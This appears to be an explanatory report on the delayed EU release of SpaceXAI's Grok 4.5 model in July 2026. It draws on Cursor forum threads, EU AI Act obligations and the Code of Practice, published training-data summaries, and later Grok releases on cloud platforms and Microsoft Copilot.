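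SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), published under the company's later name and last updated on 12 October, define "Europe" as the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. If SpaceXAI had meant to exclude that whole area in July, it could have written "Europe". This is weak evidence that it meant only the EU, though. The terms date from three months after the launch and are a contract with consumers, while the launch note was a brief notice whose writer may not have considered non-EU countries such as Norway.

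Chizhik, however, told teams in Germany, Austria and Switzerland that they would have to wait. The article cites no source for including Switzerland. It appeared in a magazine with a German edition, and Chizhik may have grouped the three countries because they share a language. Going by the companies' own wording, programmers in Zurich, Oslo and London should have had access on 8 July, but neither company confirmed this.

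### How did the companies decide who was in the EU?

A company can block a region by the country on a customer's account, the billing address, or where the customer connects from. SpaceXAI and Cursor did not say which they used.

An exchange in Cursor's feedback thread suggests that Cursor determined users' location from their internet connection. A user with the latest version could not find any Grok model in the list. When staff asked whether they were in the EU, the user replied that they were based in California but "traveling in the area for the week", and staff took that as the explanation. If Cursor had checked only the billing address, a Californian would presumably have kept access to the model.

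The second post came from a user in the EU, who shared a record of 482,900 tokens used with Grok 4.5 Fast on 9 July. The user said they had tested the model through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. They should have been blocked but got in, which also fits a check on where the connection appears to come from.

Two anecdotes can't establish the rule, and neither user mentioned a billing address. The Californian did not name the country, so the case does not show whether the block reached beyond the EU. Another user, who was outside the United States, asked whether trying Grok 4.5 through a VPN could lead to a ban. Cursor staff replied that the company generally did not ban people for using a VPN unless the activity was abusive, such as account sharing or credit card fraud.

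SpaceXAI may have used a different method for its own products. The method matters most for the API, where requests come from a customer's server rather than directly from a person. If a company in Berlin ran its software on a server in Virginia, a check on the connection would treat the company as American, while a check on the account would treat it as German. The 17 July entry in SpaceXAI's *Release Notes* announced access to the console "for EU users", but it does not show which check SpaceXAI used.

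### What EU customers saw in Cursor

Most surviving accounts come from Cursor, which had a busy public forum. Grok 4.5 was missing from Cursor's model list, and several users thought this was a bug.

One Cursor user on Windows opened the model list, clicked "Refresh" and still did not see Grok 4.5. The user filed a bug report, *Grok 4.5 Not showing in Models on 3.10.20*, and ticked the option "Cursor is unusable". Before staff replied, another user guessed the cause, writing "like me, you're also from Europe". Staff said the model was almost certainly missing because of the EU delay, and that neither refreshing nor updating would make it appear. Cursor's other models, including Composer 2.5, still worked.

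A second customer had tried both restarting and refreshing. When Cursor staff asked whether they were in the EU, the customer answered "damn unlucky" and said they had overlooked the notice. A Mac user running a version of Cursor built on 12 July searched the settings for "Grok" and got an empty list. In the Mac user's thread, *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings*, staff could not immediately tell whether the cause was the EU block or a fault. They asked the user to clear the search filter, quit and reopen Cursor, and say which region they were in.

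Because of the delay, EU subscribers also missed part of Cursor's double-usage offer, under which the $0.90 bug fix from the earlier example would have taken $0.45 from the allowance. A subscriber to Ultra, Cursor's largest plan, called it "pretty messed up" to pay for the plan and be shut out during the week of the discount. Staff replied that Ultra included a huge amount of Grok 4.5 usage even without the offer. They did not propose a separate discount period for the EU in that reply. The offer's extension to 22 July left EU subscribers a few days to use it if they had access by then.

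Other users worried about the next release. One pointed out that Musk was promising a new Grok every month, so a delay of a few weeks could leave the EU half a version or even a full one behind. The same user asked whether every future Grok and Composer model would arrive late.

### Who gave a reason?

SpaceXAI's launch notice gives a mid-July date for the EU release but doesn't explain the delay. Reporters who covered the launch gave no reason either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentioned only that the model was not yet available in the EU, and Singh and Moon repeated the mid-July date. The only explanations from SpaceXAI or Cursor came from Cursor staff replying to individual customers. Some of these replies are undated, so the table gives the earliest likely date where it can be estimated from the surrounding posts or the user's software version.

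| Date in July 2026 | Speaker | Reason given | Expected EU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | SpaceXAI, launch notice | None | Mid-July |
| 8 July | Cursor, forum announcement | None | "In the coming weeks" |
| 8 July or later | Cursor staff, to the Windows user | "Notification requirements under the EU AI Act" | "In the coming weeks" |
| About 9 July | Cursor staff, feedback thread | "Some notification requirements" for new models | "As soon as we can" |
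| About 9 July or later | Cursor staff, to the Ultra subscriber | "A regulatory requirement of the EU" | "As soon as possible" |
| Undated | Cursor staff, to the Californian | Model "in the process of being accepted in the EU" | None |
| 10 July | Chizhik, magazine article | AI Act obligations for "particularly capable models" | Mid-July |
| 12 July or later | Cursor staff, to the Mac user | "EU AI Act notice requirements" | None |

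Cursor's staff pointed to notification or notice as the reason in three separate threads, so this was probably the explanation the company had given them rather than one employee's guess. Cursor was also in a good position to know, because it was SpaceXAI's partner in training the model.

The reply to the Californian traveller describes the model as "being accepted", which sounds as though it needs the regulator's approval. A company that only has to notify a regulator need not wait for permission. The phrase was most likely loose wording, since it comes from a cheerful one-line answer and no other staff reply in these threads mentions approval.

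Even in their more careful replies, staff did not say which provision of the AI Act applied, which authority had to be notified, what the notification had to contain or whether anyone had sent it. They wrote that "we" had to comply, although the duty may have fallen on only one of the two companies. The explanation is plausible because the AI Act does require notification for the most capable models, but staff did not say why this should delay a release.

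### What SpaceXAI's own paperwork adds

SpaceXAI published one document under the AI Act that bears on the timing. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which still uses the old company name, broadly describes the model's training data. It names xAI LLC as the provider and a firm in Tallinn, Estonia, as its authorised representative, and does not mention Cursor. This suggests that the legal duties for Grok 4.5 lay with SpaceXAI, and that Cursor's staff were describing their partner's obligation when they wrote "we".

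The summary was last updated on 8 July, the day of the launch, and gives 14 July, six days later, as the date the company placed the model on the EU market. SpaceXAI therefore seems to have had a particular day in mind when it told customers "mid-July". Its partner Cursor gave a more cautious estimate of "coming weeks".

The document also shows that SpaceXAI was preparing AI Act paperwork for this model when it launched. That is consistent with what Cursor's staff told users but does not confirm it, because a public summary of training data is not a notification to a regulator. The company did not mention a notification in the summary or explain there why EU customers had to wait.

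### Musk, the Commission and the press

Neither Musk nor the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appears to have commented publicly on the delay. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, written in late July, also found no public reaction to the training-data summary from the Commission or its AI Office, which supervises such models. It warned against reading this silence as approval or criticism.

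Chizhik's article adds no evidence to what Cursor's staff had written, although it is easy to mistake for independent confirmation. Chizhik twice states as fact, in the main text and in a list of frequently asked questions, that the AI Act's compliance requirements were the reason for the block, but names no source and also writes that SpaceXAI had not given a detailed reason. Chizhik may have read the replies on Cursor's forum, where staff had begun to mention notification by about 9 July, or may have inferred the cause from the law.

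In late August, after the console had opened to EU users, SpaceXAI's page for the model still listed only two server regions, both in the United States. The company could evidently serve European customers from there, so a shortage of servers in Europe does not explain the delay.

Other AI companies have also delayed models in the EU, though one of Cursor's EU customers asked why Grok 4.5 was the only new model not to appear there on release, and another asked Cursor staff how "all the other labs" avoided such delays. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It records that leading AI companies had sometimes released models late in the EU and the UK, or not at all.

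## Does the EU AI Act explain the delay?

The AI Act only partly explains the delay. Cursor's staff were right that companies must notify the European Commission about the most capable models, and SpaceXAI also had to prepare several documents before releasing Grok 4.5 in the EU. But the Act does not require a company to wait after notifying the Commission, and the Commission does not approve models before release, so SpaceXAI could have opened EU access on 8 July if its paperwork was complete. Most likely some of it was unfinished, or the company wanted more time to check it, though neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor has confirmed this.

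### Which duties applied to Grok 4.5?

The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Grok 4.5 is clearly a general-purpose model.

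A company comes under these rules when it places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines this as first making the model available there, whether through an API, download, cloud service or application. This is probably why Cursor held the model back too. If Cursor had given EU users Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the model would have been on the EU market six days before the date in SpaceXAI's paperwork. The same would presumably apply to a gateway such as OpenRouter, if it served EU customers in those six days.

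Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the legal definition, which covers risks from the most capable models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, 100 times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold.

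SpaceXAI's public training summary does not include a compute figure, but Grok 4.5 almost certainly passed the threshold of 10^25 operations. If 20,000 of the Nvidia GB300 chips used in its training each completed 10^15 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for this hardware, they would reach the threshold in about six days. The amount of training data also suggests that Grok 4.5 passed it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for every token of data. SpaceXAI reported more than 10 trillion text tokens, and a model trained on that much data passes the threshold at about 170 billion parameters.

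SpaceXAI therefore had four groups of duties:

- **Notification.** The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for systemic risk or when the provider learns that it will.
- **Documentation.** Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build the model into their products. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training content.
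- **Representation.** A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it places the model on the market.
- **Safety and security.** Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

### When did the duties take effect?

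These duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, in the last month of that first year. The duties were already binding, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring them. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Grok 4.5 is too new to qualify for the later deadline.

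The AI Omnibus, a 2026 change to the EU AI Act, moved the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools used by employers or the police, to December 2027 and later. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

### What does the Code of Practice add?

The Act sets few exact deadlines for safety work. More are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents.

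The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The company must confirm it within four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The two-week rule should not delay every release, because a company writes the framework once and then updates it, and the separate rules on updates set no such interval before a launch. SpaceXAI had agreed to the chapter a year earlier and had released other models since, so it presumably had a framework by July 2026.

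The second document, a model report, is specific to the model and takes far more work. In it, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it tested for them and what it found. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also describes its security measures and how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. All of this has to reach the AI Office by the time the company places the model on the EU market.

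As an exception, companies can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must still justify the risks and describe any important changes to the wider risk landscape. If SpaceXAI had used this exception for an EU launch on 8 July, the full report would have been due around 29 July.

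The exception does not cover the risk assessment. Companies must complete a full assessment before placing the model on the market. If they find the risks unacceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Samwald and colleagues call the submission of each document a "notification", in sections headed "Framework notifications" and "Model Report notifications". So when Cursor's staff wrote about "notification requirements", they may have meant the model report rather than the short notice under Article 52. That would make their explanation more convincing, because a company can't finish a model report until it has tested something close to the final model.

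### Did xAI sign the Code?

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the company's intention on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties took effect. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms the signature in a note below the list of companies that signed the whole Code, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, it must show by other adequate means that it meets those parts of the Act.

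The Grok 4.5 training summary appears to contradict this. In it, xAI ticked "No" to a question about whether the provider has signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights" from the exception for text and data mining. This exception in EU copyright law lets companies analyse works by computer unless the owners opt out. Maynard reported that xAI "states that it has not signed the GPAI Code of Practice", but the question was narrower than that.

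Those commitments belong to the copyright chapter, which xAI did not sign, so "No" was the correct answer and does not conflict with the Commission's list. SpaceXAI had committed to the safety deadlines described above, and they applied to Grok 4.5, but missing one would not automatically violate the Act.

### What did SpaceXAI disclose about the training data?

The training-content summary is a standard form with checkboxes and short text fields. In its five-page version for Grok 4.5, xAI ticked the largest size band for every type of data it used.

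| Type of data | Amount reported for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours |
| Video | More than 1 million hours |

These bands are of little use for comparing Grok 4.5 with other models, because the top band has no upper limit. Maynard found that six of the 11 models in a dataset of such summaries were in the top band for text. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with just 3 billion parameters.

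xAI answered "Yes" to all six categories of data source in Maynard's comparison: public datasets, licensed data, other private data from third parties, web pages collected by its own crawler, user data, and synthetic data (generated by AI models). Meta and OpenAI did the same for Muse Spark and GPT-5.5. xAI also ticked "Yes" for other sources, which it described as data that it and third parties create to improve the model on a wide variety of tasks.

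The licensed data consisted of text and images, not audio or video. The crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026, so SpaceXAI was still gathering data within about five weeks of the launch. The company wrote that it respects opt-outs and, for example, does not train on the posts of X users who have opted out.

Other answers are vague. xAI listed only types of site, such as patent databases and community sites, when asked for the most relevant websites it had crawled. Under large public datasets, it named no dataset and wrote that its main source was publicly available content from the internet. It also entered "Not applicable" in the field for publicly known private datasets from third parties, although Cursor had publicly described its contribution of coding data. Perhaps xAI did not regard that data as a publicly known dataset.

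Vague answers were common across the industry. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The group singled out xAI for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content, although that section does list general measures, including keyword rules and automated classifiers. Nobody has independently audited the answers.

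The summary probably did not cause the delay. Providers must publish it by the day they place the model on the EU market, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template* explains. SpaceXAI's summary was dated 8 July and named the company's Estonian representative, so the company seems to have had both the summary and the representative in place on launch day.

### Did SpaceXAI have to wait for the Commission?

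Article 52 requires a provider to notify the European Commission, not to ask for its permission, and sets no waiting period between notification and release. The Commission says providers send documents to the AI Office through an online platform, EU SEND. Filing the notice therefore need not take long once it is ready.

The Commission makes some decisions under Article 52, but none of them is an approval. A provider can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. While the Commission considers the argument, the model keeps its classification, and nothing in the procedure bars the provider from releasing it. The provider's extra duties end if the Commission accepts the argument and continue if it doesn't.

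The Commission's strongest powers apply after a model's release. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test a model, require new safeguards and, in serious cases, make the provider restrict or withdraw the model. It did not yet have these powers in July.

By 8 July, SpaceXAI had listed 14 July as the EU release date in the training summary, which is further evidence that it was not waiting for a regulator's approval. A company waiting for approval would not normally know the exact day it could launch. A fixed date fits better with an internal schedule for finishing and checking documents.

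| Requirement | Deadline | Ready on 8 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Two weeks after passing the threshold, or after learning that the model will pass it | Unclear |
| EU representative | Before EU release | Apparently yes |
| Training-content summary | By EU release | Apparently yes |
| Evaluation and risk assessment | Before EU release | Unclear |
| Safety framework | Two weeks before EU release | Probably, from earlier models |
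| Model report | By EU release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Unclear |

Of the unclear items, the assessment and the model report are the most likely causes of a short delay. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) also lists evaluation among the steps a provider must complete before first placing a model on the market. SpaceXAI could release the model elsewhere while this work continued, because the EU deadlines depend on the EU release.

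A new framework could still explain the delay. If SpaceXAI had confirmed one on 30 June, around the time SpaceX and Tesla were testing the model privately, the earliest release date the Code allowed would have been two weeks later, on 14 July. The dates fit this explanation, but it is speculation.

### Could earlier notification have avoided the gap?

If the Article 52 notice was the problem, SpaceXAI could have avoided the delay by sending it earlier. Recital 112 in the Act's introductory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power for them in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

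SpaceXAI must have known well before 8 July that Grok 4.5 exceeded 10^25 operations, since the model was already in private testing by late June. Even if the company had only found out at the end of June, its two-week deadline would have expired on 14 July. It more likely knew when it reserved the chips, in which case the deadline passed much earlier. Delaying the EU release would not have extended the deadline, which depends on the model's training and not on its launch.

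Earlier notification would not have been enough if the model report was late. SpaceXAI collected training data until June and launched in early July, which left little time to test the finished model and write up the results. It could have drafted much of the report during training and submitted an interim version at launch. It could also have delayed the whole release by six days, but it had just moved the launch up by a day and evidently did not want to wait.

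### Why did other companies' models arrive on time?

An EU customer asked on Cursor's forum how other labs avoided delays. The Act alone can't explain this, because those labs had the same legal duties. They may have prepared earlier, or been more willing to launch with some paperwork unfinished. OpenAI's records suggest it did some of both.

The closest comparison is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) gives 9 July as Luna's publication date, the day after Grok 4.5 came out. This is a general release date, so EU customers may not have had Luna that day. The lab found a training summary for Luna, last updated on 23 July, but none for Sol or Terra in early August. It noted that one summary might cover several versions if they share a base model.

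Two of OpenAI's other summaries were last updated even later. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives 23 April as the EU release date and 29 July as the date of its last update. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives an EU release date of 11 December 2025 and was last updated on 30 July 2026.

| Model | Release date | Date on training summary | Difference |
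|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days after release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 97 days after release |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 14 days after release |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 6 days before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 1 day before release |

*Release dates are for the EU market, except Luna's, which is the general publication date.*

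A last-update date may be later than the date of first publication. Maynard had included a GPT-5.5 summary in a comparison by 23 July, so an earlier copy must have existed. Still, the two late-July updates came only days before the Commission could start issuing fines, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* was ready the day before that model's EU release in September. OpenAI seems to have prepared its summaries more promptly once enforcement began.

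OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 came out in 2025 with only brief descriptions of their training data, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged far short of what the official form requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five public summaries by 12 January 2026. On 7 August, after enforcement had begun, AI Accountability Lab counted 39 but thought about 20 models still lacked one. A company could evidently launch in the EU without the summary the Act required and face no immediate consequences.

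The training summary is only one part of the paperwork, so a company that was late with it may still have had its safety documents ready on time. OpenAI had some advantages in preparing those documents. It had signed the whole Code, and its help page, *EU AI Act*, describes a standing governance framework that sets out how its safety practices fit the Code. OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 in preview before general release, and by then it had published a system card, a report on the model's safety tests, which it planned to update for the full launch. A system card is not the model report that the Code requires, but much of the same testing can be used for both.

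### Was it reasonable to be cautious?

SpaceXAI had good reasons to finish its paperwork before releasing Grok 4.5 in the EU. The duties were already law, whether or not the Commission could issue fines. Enforcement was also due to begin on 2 August, 19 days after the planned EU release. The model would still be on sale then, so any missing document would have become a more serious problem.

The company's partial signature of the Code strengthens this argument. OpenAI and Google could rely on the Code for transparency and copyright, while SpaceXAI had to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate. A lawyer advising SpaceXAI might well have wanted another week to check them, and a six-day delay in one region would hardly affect SpaceXAI's sales.

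The Commission had, however, tried to prevent this kind of delay. During the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with companies that followed the Code so they could release models in the EU "without delay". It also promised not to consider them in breach of the Code if they didn't carry out every commitment immediately. SpaceXAI could have claimed this leniency for the safety chapter, which covers the model report. Even after August, the AI Office described technical discussions with providers as its preferred first step, according to Wilson Sonsini, so an immediate fine over a late document was unlikely.

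Delaying the EU release was therefore a reasonable precaution, but the Act did not require SpaceXAI to launch elsewhere first. The company could have prepared the EU documents while developing the model, as expected under the Act, and released it everywhere on the same day.

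## When did EU access follow, and did later Grok releases arrive on time?

SpaceXAI announced on 17 July 2026 that people in the EU could use Grok 4.5 through its developer console, nine days after the model launched elsewhere. Cursor opened EU access to the model sometime between 14 and 26 July, and SpaceXAI probably did so in Grok Build between 14 and 17 July. The two companies announced no EU delay for Grok 4.6 in August. Microsoft left the EU out of a Grok preview in September, but that was most likely Microsoft's own decision.

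### The date for each route

The API has the firmest date for EU access. SpaceXAI's developer release notes list EU console access on 17 July, three days after the EU release date in the company's training-content summary. SpaceXAI had set the 14 July date in advance, so the release may have slipped, or the company may have opened another of its products that day and the console later.

SpaceXAI does not seem to have announced a separate date for Grok Build. In its launch notice, it gave a single expected date for all its products and the console, so they probably opened together or within a few days of each other. Grok Build also accepts an API key in place of a subscription, so an EU programmer who created a key on 17 July should have been able to run Grok 4.5 there that day and pay by the token, unless Grok Build had its own location check.

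For Cursor, the evidence gives only a range of dates for when EU access began. The Mac user in *Grok 4.5 not showing in agents dropdown or model settings* had a version of Cursor built at 21:39 UTC on 12 July, almost midnight in Berlin. Cursor's staff must have replied after that, most likely on 13 July or later. They wrote that refreshing would not make the model appear in the EU "until it's enabled", so as far as they knew, it was still blocked.

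If SpaceXAI kept to its planned EU date of 14 July, Cursor can't have opened access there before that day. That makes the earliest possible date one day later.

Cursor's forum announcement indicates that EU access began by 26 July at the latest. Cursor left its promise of EU access "in the coming weeks" in the post and added that Grok 4.5 "is now available everywhere!" A copy stored that day contains the new sentence, but Cursor could have added it well before then.

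| Route | EU access opened | Days after 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| API, through the SpaceXAI console | 17 July, as announced | 9 |
| Grok Build | Probably 14 to 17 July | 6 to 9 |
| Cursor | 14 to 26 July | 6 to 18 |

Cursor probably opened EU access nearer the start of its possible date range. It had little reason to keep waiting once SpaceXAI had placed the model on the EU market, and paying customers were missing a discount that ran until 22 July. Posts in Cursor's feedback thread from roughly the second half of July include plenty of complaints about Grok 4.5 but none about missing EU access. This is only weak support, because people who get what they were waiting for don't always write to say so.

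The word "everywhere" also means that Norway, Switzerland and the UK had access by 26 July, whether or not Cursor had blocked them along with the EU.

Both companies provided EU access when they said they would. SpaceXAI had said "mid-July", which 17 July reasonably fits. Cursor had said "in the coming weeks", and even 26 July would have been less than three weeks after the launch. EU customers could already get Grok 4.5 from both companies by the time GitHub added it to Copilot on 28 July.

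### An earlier delay, with Grok 3

Europeans had also waited for an earlier model, Grok 3. In early 2025, xAI made it available to all X users except those in Europe, according to MSPoweruser's *Why is xAI's new Grok 3 model not available in Europe?* The article attributed the exclusion to concerns about data protection and privacy.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can't have caused the earlier EU delay, because they took effect in August 2025, about six months after Grok 3 was released. The two delays therefore had different explanations. They also affected different people, since Grok 3 was mainly a chatbot for X users and the launch notice for Grok 4.5 was aimed at programmers.

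### Did Grok 4.6 reach the EU on time?

SpaceXAI and Cursor released Grok 4.6 around 12 August, about five weeks after Grok 4.5. It seems to have reached both companies' EU customers the same day. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* described the model as available in Cursor, Grok Build and the SpaceXAI API, and through OpenRouter, Vercel and Cloudflare, and made no exception for the EU.

The forum post is better evidence than the blog, because Cursor announced the EU exclusion on its forum in July. A copy of Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!* from 13 August, a day or so after the release, contains no such notice. If Cursor had blocked the EU again, it would presumably have said so there, particularly after so many customers had reported the missing model as a bug.

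The simplest reading is that EU customers had Grok 4.6 on the first day, though neither company appears to have confirmed this outright. If so, they had the whole of Cursor's double-usage week for the new model, after missing at least part of the offer for Grok 4.5.

This partly addresses the forum user's fear that the EU would always be half a version or more behind. The nine-day wait for the API was about a quarter of the 35 days between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. The wait for Cursor would have reached half of that interval only if access came at the very end of the range of possible dates.

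Several factors may explain why Grok 4.6's release went more smoothly. SpaceXAI had just completed the EU paperwork for a closely related model and could probably reuse much of the risk assessment. Cursor wrote that Grok 4.6 had a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5, and that the companies had tested it more widely before release than any earlier model. The European Commission could also issue fines by then, which gave SpaceXAI a stronger reason to prepare early.

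### Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud

Many large companies get their AI models from a cloud provider they already use. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for this, went directly from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.6, according to Classmethod's *I tried xAI's Grok 4.6, which became available on Amazon Bedrock*, so the AWS listing for Grok 4.5 in July must have been outside Bedrock.

AWS's documentation page for the model, *Grok 4.6*, gives 18 August as the launch date on Bedrock. AWS announced the launch on 19 August in *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), and SpaceXAI announced it the same day in *Grok 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). American and European Bedrock customers both waited about a week after the model's first release.

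AWS divides its data centres into regions, and Grok 4.6 was available from every region that has Bedrock. Six of these are in the EU: Frankfurt, Ireland, Milan, Paris, Spain and Stockholm. The others include London and Zurich. Classmethod had found Grok 4.3 in only one region, in Oregon.

Some European customers' text may leave the EU when they use the model. A developer in Paris can send a request to the Paris region, but only through the global version of the service. AWS then forwards the request to any commercial region in the world where the model is available, and returns the answer through Paris.

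American customers can choose a US version instead, which keeps processing inside the United States and costs 10% more, at $2.20 per million input tokens and $6.60 per million output tokens. AWS lists no equivalent EU version for Grok 4.6, so a bank that must process its data inside the EU could not use the model on Bedrock, even though AWS offered it in Frankfurt.

Google's cloud service also had no EU option. According to Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6*, Google released the model there on 21 August with only a global endpoint (an address for requests from anywhere) and a US option. Customers could send only 13 requests and 188,000 input tokens per minute. That token limit was about a third of the model's 524,288-token context window on the service.

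For a customer with strict rules on where data may go, this limit has much the same effect as a release delay, although it isn't one. The AI Act does not require a company to run its model on servers in the EU. SpaceXAI's own API for Grok 4.5 had the same limit.

### What is known about Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 would be a better test of whether SpaceXAI had fixed the problem. Grok 4.6 built on Grok 4.5, but SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.7 on a new, larger base model, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. SpaceXAI would therefore have had to redo more of the earlier safety work.

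The evidence that Grok 4.7 reached the EU on time is weaker. SpaceXAI had released the model by October, but the copy of Cursor's page dates from 19 November. The page describes the model as "available today" and mentions no EU exclusion, but Cursor could have removed a temporary note by then, as it may have done on the German page for Grok 4.5. The page therefore shows that no exclusion announced by Cursor was still in force in November, but not that EU customers had Grok 4.7 on its first day.

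AWS had added Grok 4.7 to Bedrock by 7 November, when a copy of its *xAI* documentation page listed the model alongside Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.3. The copy is from the documentation site for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud that Amazon runs inside the EU for customers with strict data rules. According to a notice at the top of the page, services may differ in that cloud, so the list does not prove that any Grok model runs there.

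| Model and first release | Cursor in the EU | SpaceXAI API in the EU | Amazon Bedrock in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, 8 July | 6 to 18 days late | 9 days late | Never offered |
| Grok 4.6, about 12 August | Apparently the same day | Apparently the same day | 18 August, as in the US |
| Grok 4.7, by October | No exclusion in November; first day unconfirmed | First day unconfirmed | On Bedrock by 7 November; EU date unconfirmed |

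### Why did Microsoft leave Europe out in September?

In September, Microsoft began adding Grok models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, starting with customers in Frontier, its programme for trying features early. *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) quoted Microsoft's notice on 17 September. The notice ruled out Grok for Frontier customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) "during the preview".

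Microsoft most likely made the decision, because the preview was part of its product and SpaceXAI was already selling Grok 4.6 to European customers through other companies. A contract between the two could have limited the regions, but neither company published anything suggesting that one did.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Anthropic's models are off by default in the same three areas, the EU, EFTA and the UK, but a global administrator can switch them on for their organisation. European administrators did not have that choice during the Grok preview.

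Microsoft had restricted Grok by region before. In February 2026, it offered Grok 4.1 Fast only to US customers of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, according to a Microsoft notice republished by PupuWeb (2026). The model was off until an administrator enabled it, because it came from an outside provider.

The notice that Quickenden quoted gave no reason for the exclusion. The AI Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it does not apply in the UK or Switzerland. Data protection law fits the list of excluded countries better, because they all have the EU's rules or similar ones. Quickenden reported that Microsoft would add SpaceXAI to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. A company might well want to check a new subprocessor against data protection law before sending it customers' Word documents.

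Microsoft's approach differed from that of its subsidiary GitHub, which had started offering Grok 4.5 seven weeks earlier. EU customers who wanted Grok in Office documents may instead have been able to use SpaceXAI's own plugins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which it had advertised in the Grok 4.5 launch notice. The July exclusion covered all of SpaceXAI's products, so it presumably applied to the plugins until the other products became available in the EU.

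### Can people still use Grok 4.5?

Grok 4.5 is still available, but SpaceXAI and Cursor have both moved on to newer models. It was the default in Grok Build for about five weeks. Grok 4.6 had replaced it by September, and Grok 4.7 has probably replaced Grok 4.6 since.

Cursor now promotes Grok 4.7 as its most capable model for long coding jobs and office work. It is less clear which model new users get by default now that Cursor has ended its promotion of Grok 4.5 in new chats.

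When Grok 4.6 came out, Cursor told users that Grok 4.5 "remains available", and Cursor still listed a price for it in November. The X Subscription's cheapest paid plan also includes Grok 4.5. In October, developers could still use the model through SpaceXAI's API at the launch prices for input and output. Bedrock customers have to choose a different Grok model.

Most people have little financial reason to stay with Grok 4.5. Cursor gave Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 the same starting price as Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 Fast costs $18 per million output tokens, while Cursor priced the fast version of Grok 4.6 at $12, twice the standard rate. Grok 4.5 mainly suits people whose plan includes it and teams that have tested their software with it and don't want to retest.
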